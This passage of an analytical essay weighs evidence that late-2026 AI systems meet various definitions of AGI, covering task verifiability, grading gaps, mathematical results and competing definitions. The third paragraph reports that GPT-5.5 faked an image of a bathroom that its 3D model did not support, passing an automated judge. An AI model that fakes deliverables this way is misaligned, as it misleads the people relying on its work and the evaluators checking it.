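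Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check work compared with checkable work, because developers can still train on it, though more slowly, and because skills carry over from checkable work. In a test from the nonprofit Redwood Research, models rate more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and Todd extrapolates that they will match experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

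The legal result is good evidence that progress isn't limited to mathematics and code. Some of his other examples are weaker. He notes that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated and that these books earn about a tenth of revenue, but sales don't show that the books are good.

Automatic checks also overstate how well the models perform. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of running tests on it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on earlier models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't support, which can be caught only by opening the 3D file. So part of the gap in performance between checkable and open-ended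 work comes from how the work is graded.

The explanation still works best in mathematics, because checking a complete proof can catch almost any error. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society noted in September that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

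These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine familiar material. They also count against Goertzel's remark that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, unless he meant only his own daily use of it. But they are mainly evidence about difficulty, because a system can find a proof that experts had failed to find without being able to do any new kind of task. The comparison with Deep Blue is limited, since mathematics is far broader than chess. Still, Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is better evidence than these results about whether it can run a sales department.

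### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the argument goes away once each side states its definition:

| What "AGI" requires | Who uses it | Do systems of late 2026 meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many kinds of task, without direct training for each | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, and they have for years |
| Enough breadth and depth, with gaps allowed | Chen and his co-authors | Arguably, for work on a computer |
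| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Probably not |
| Eight of ten varied tasks, three of them at prize-winning level | Marcus and Brundage | Doubtful |
| Learning from less than a person needs | Bach | No, if the original training counts |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach can both be right about Astra, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about what a system can do and Bach about what it took to get there. Walsh could also win his bet about the eight-year-old without refuting Chen and his co-authors, who never required a system to have no gaps.

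If Brockman meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, his claim conflicts with Hong's results, the results from the freelance projects and OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work. The definition also has a weakness, which Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised in Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If AI made translation almost free, translation might no longer count as "economically valuable work", and the threshold would move even though no model had changed.

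Disagreements about the future are more substantial. In January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours near the top of her range. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, and reports of a horizon as long as a working week suggest that she was right to revise it. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

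Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, while Todd expects the gap to close within a few years. If Todd is right, METR's staff should soon receive an AI-designed evaluation that they would want to use.
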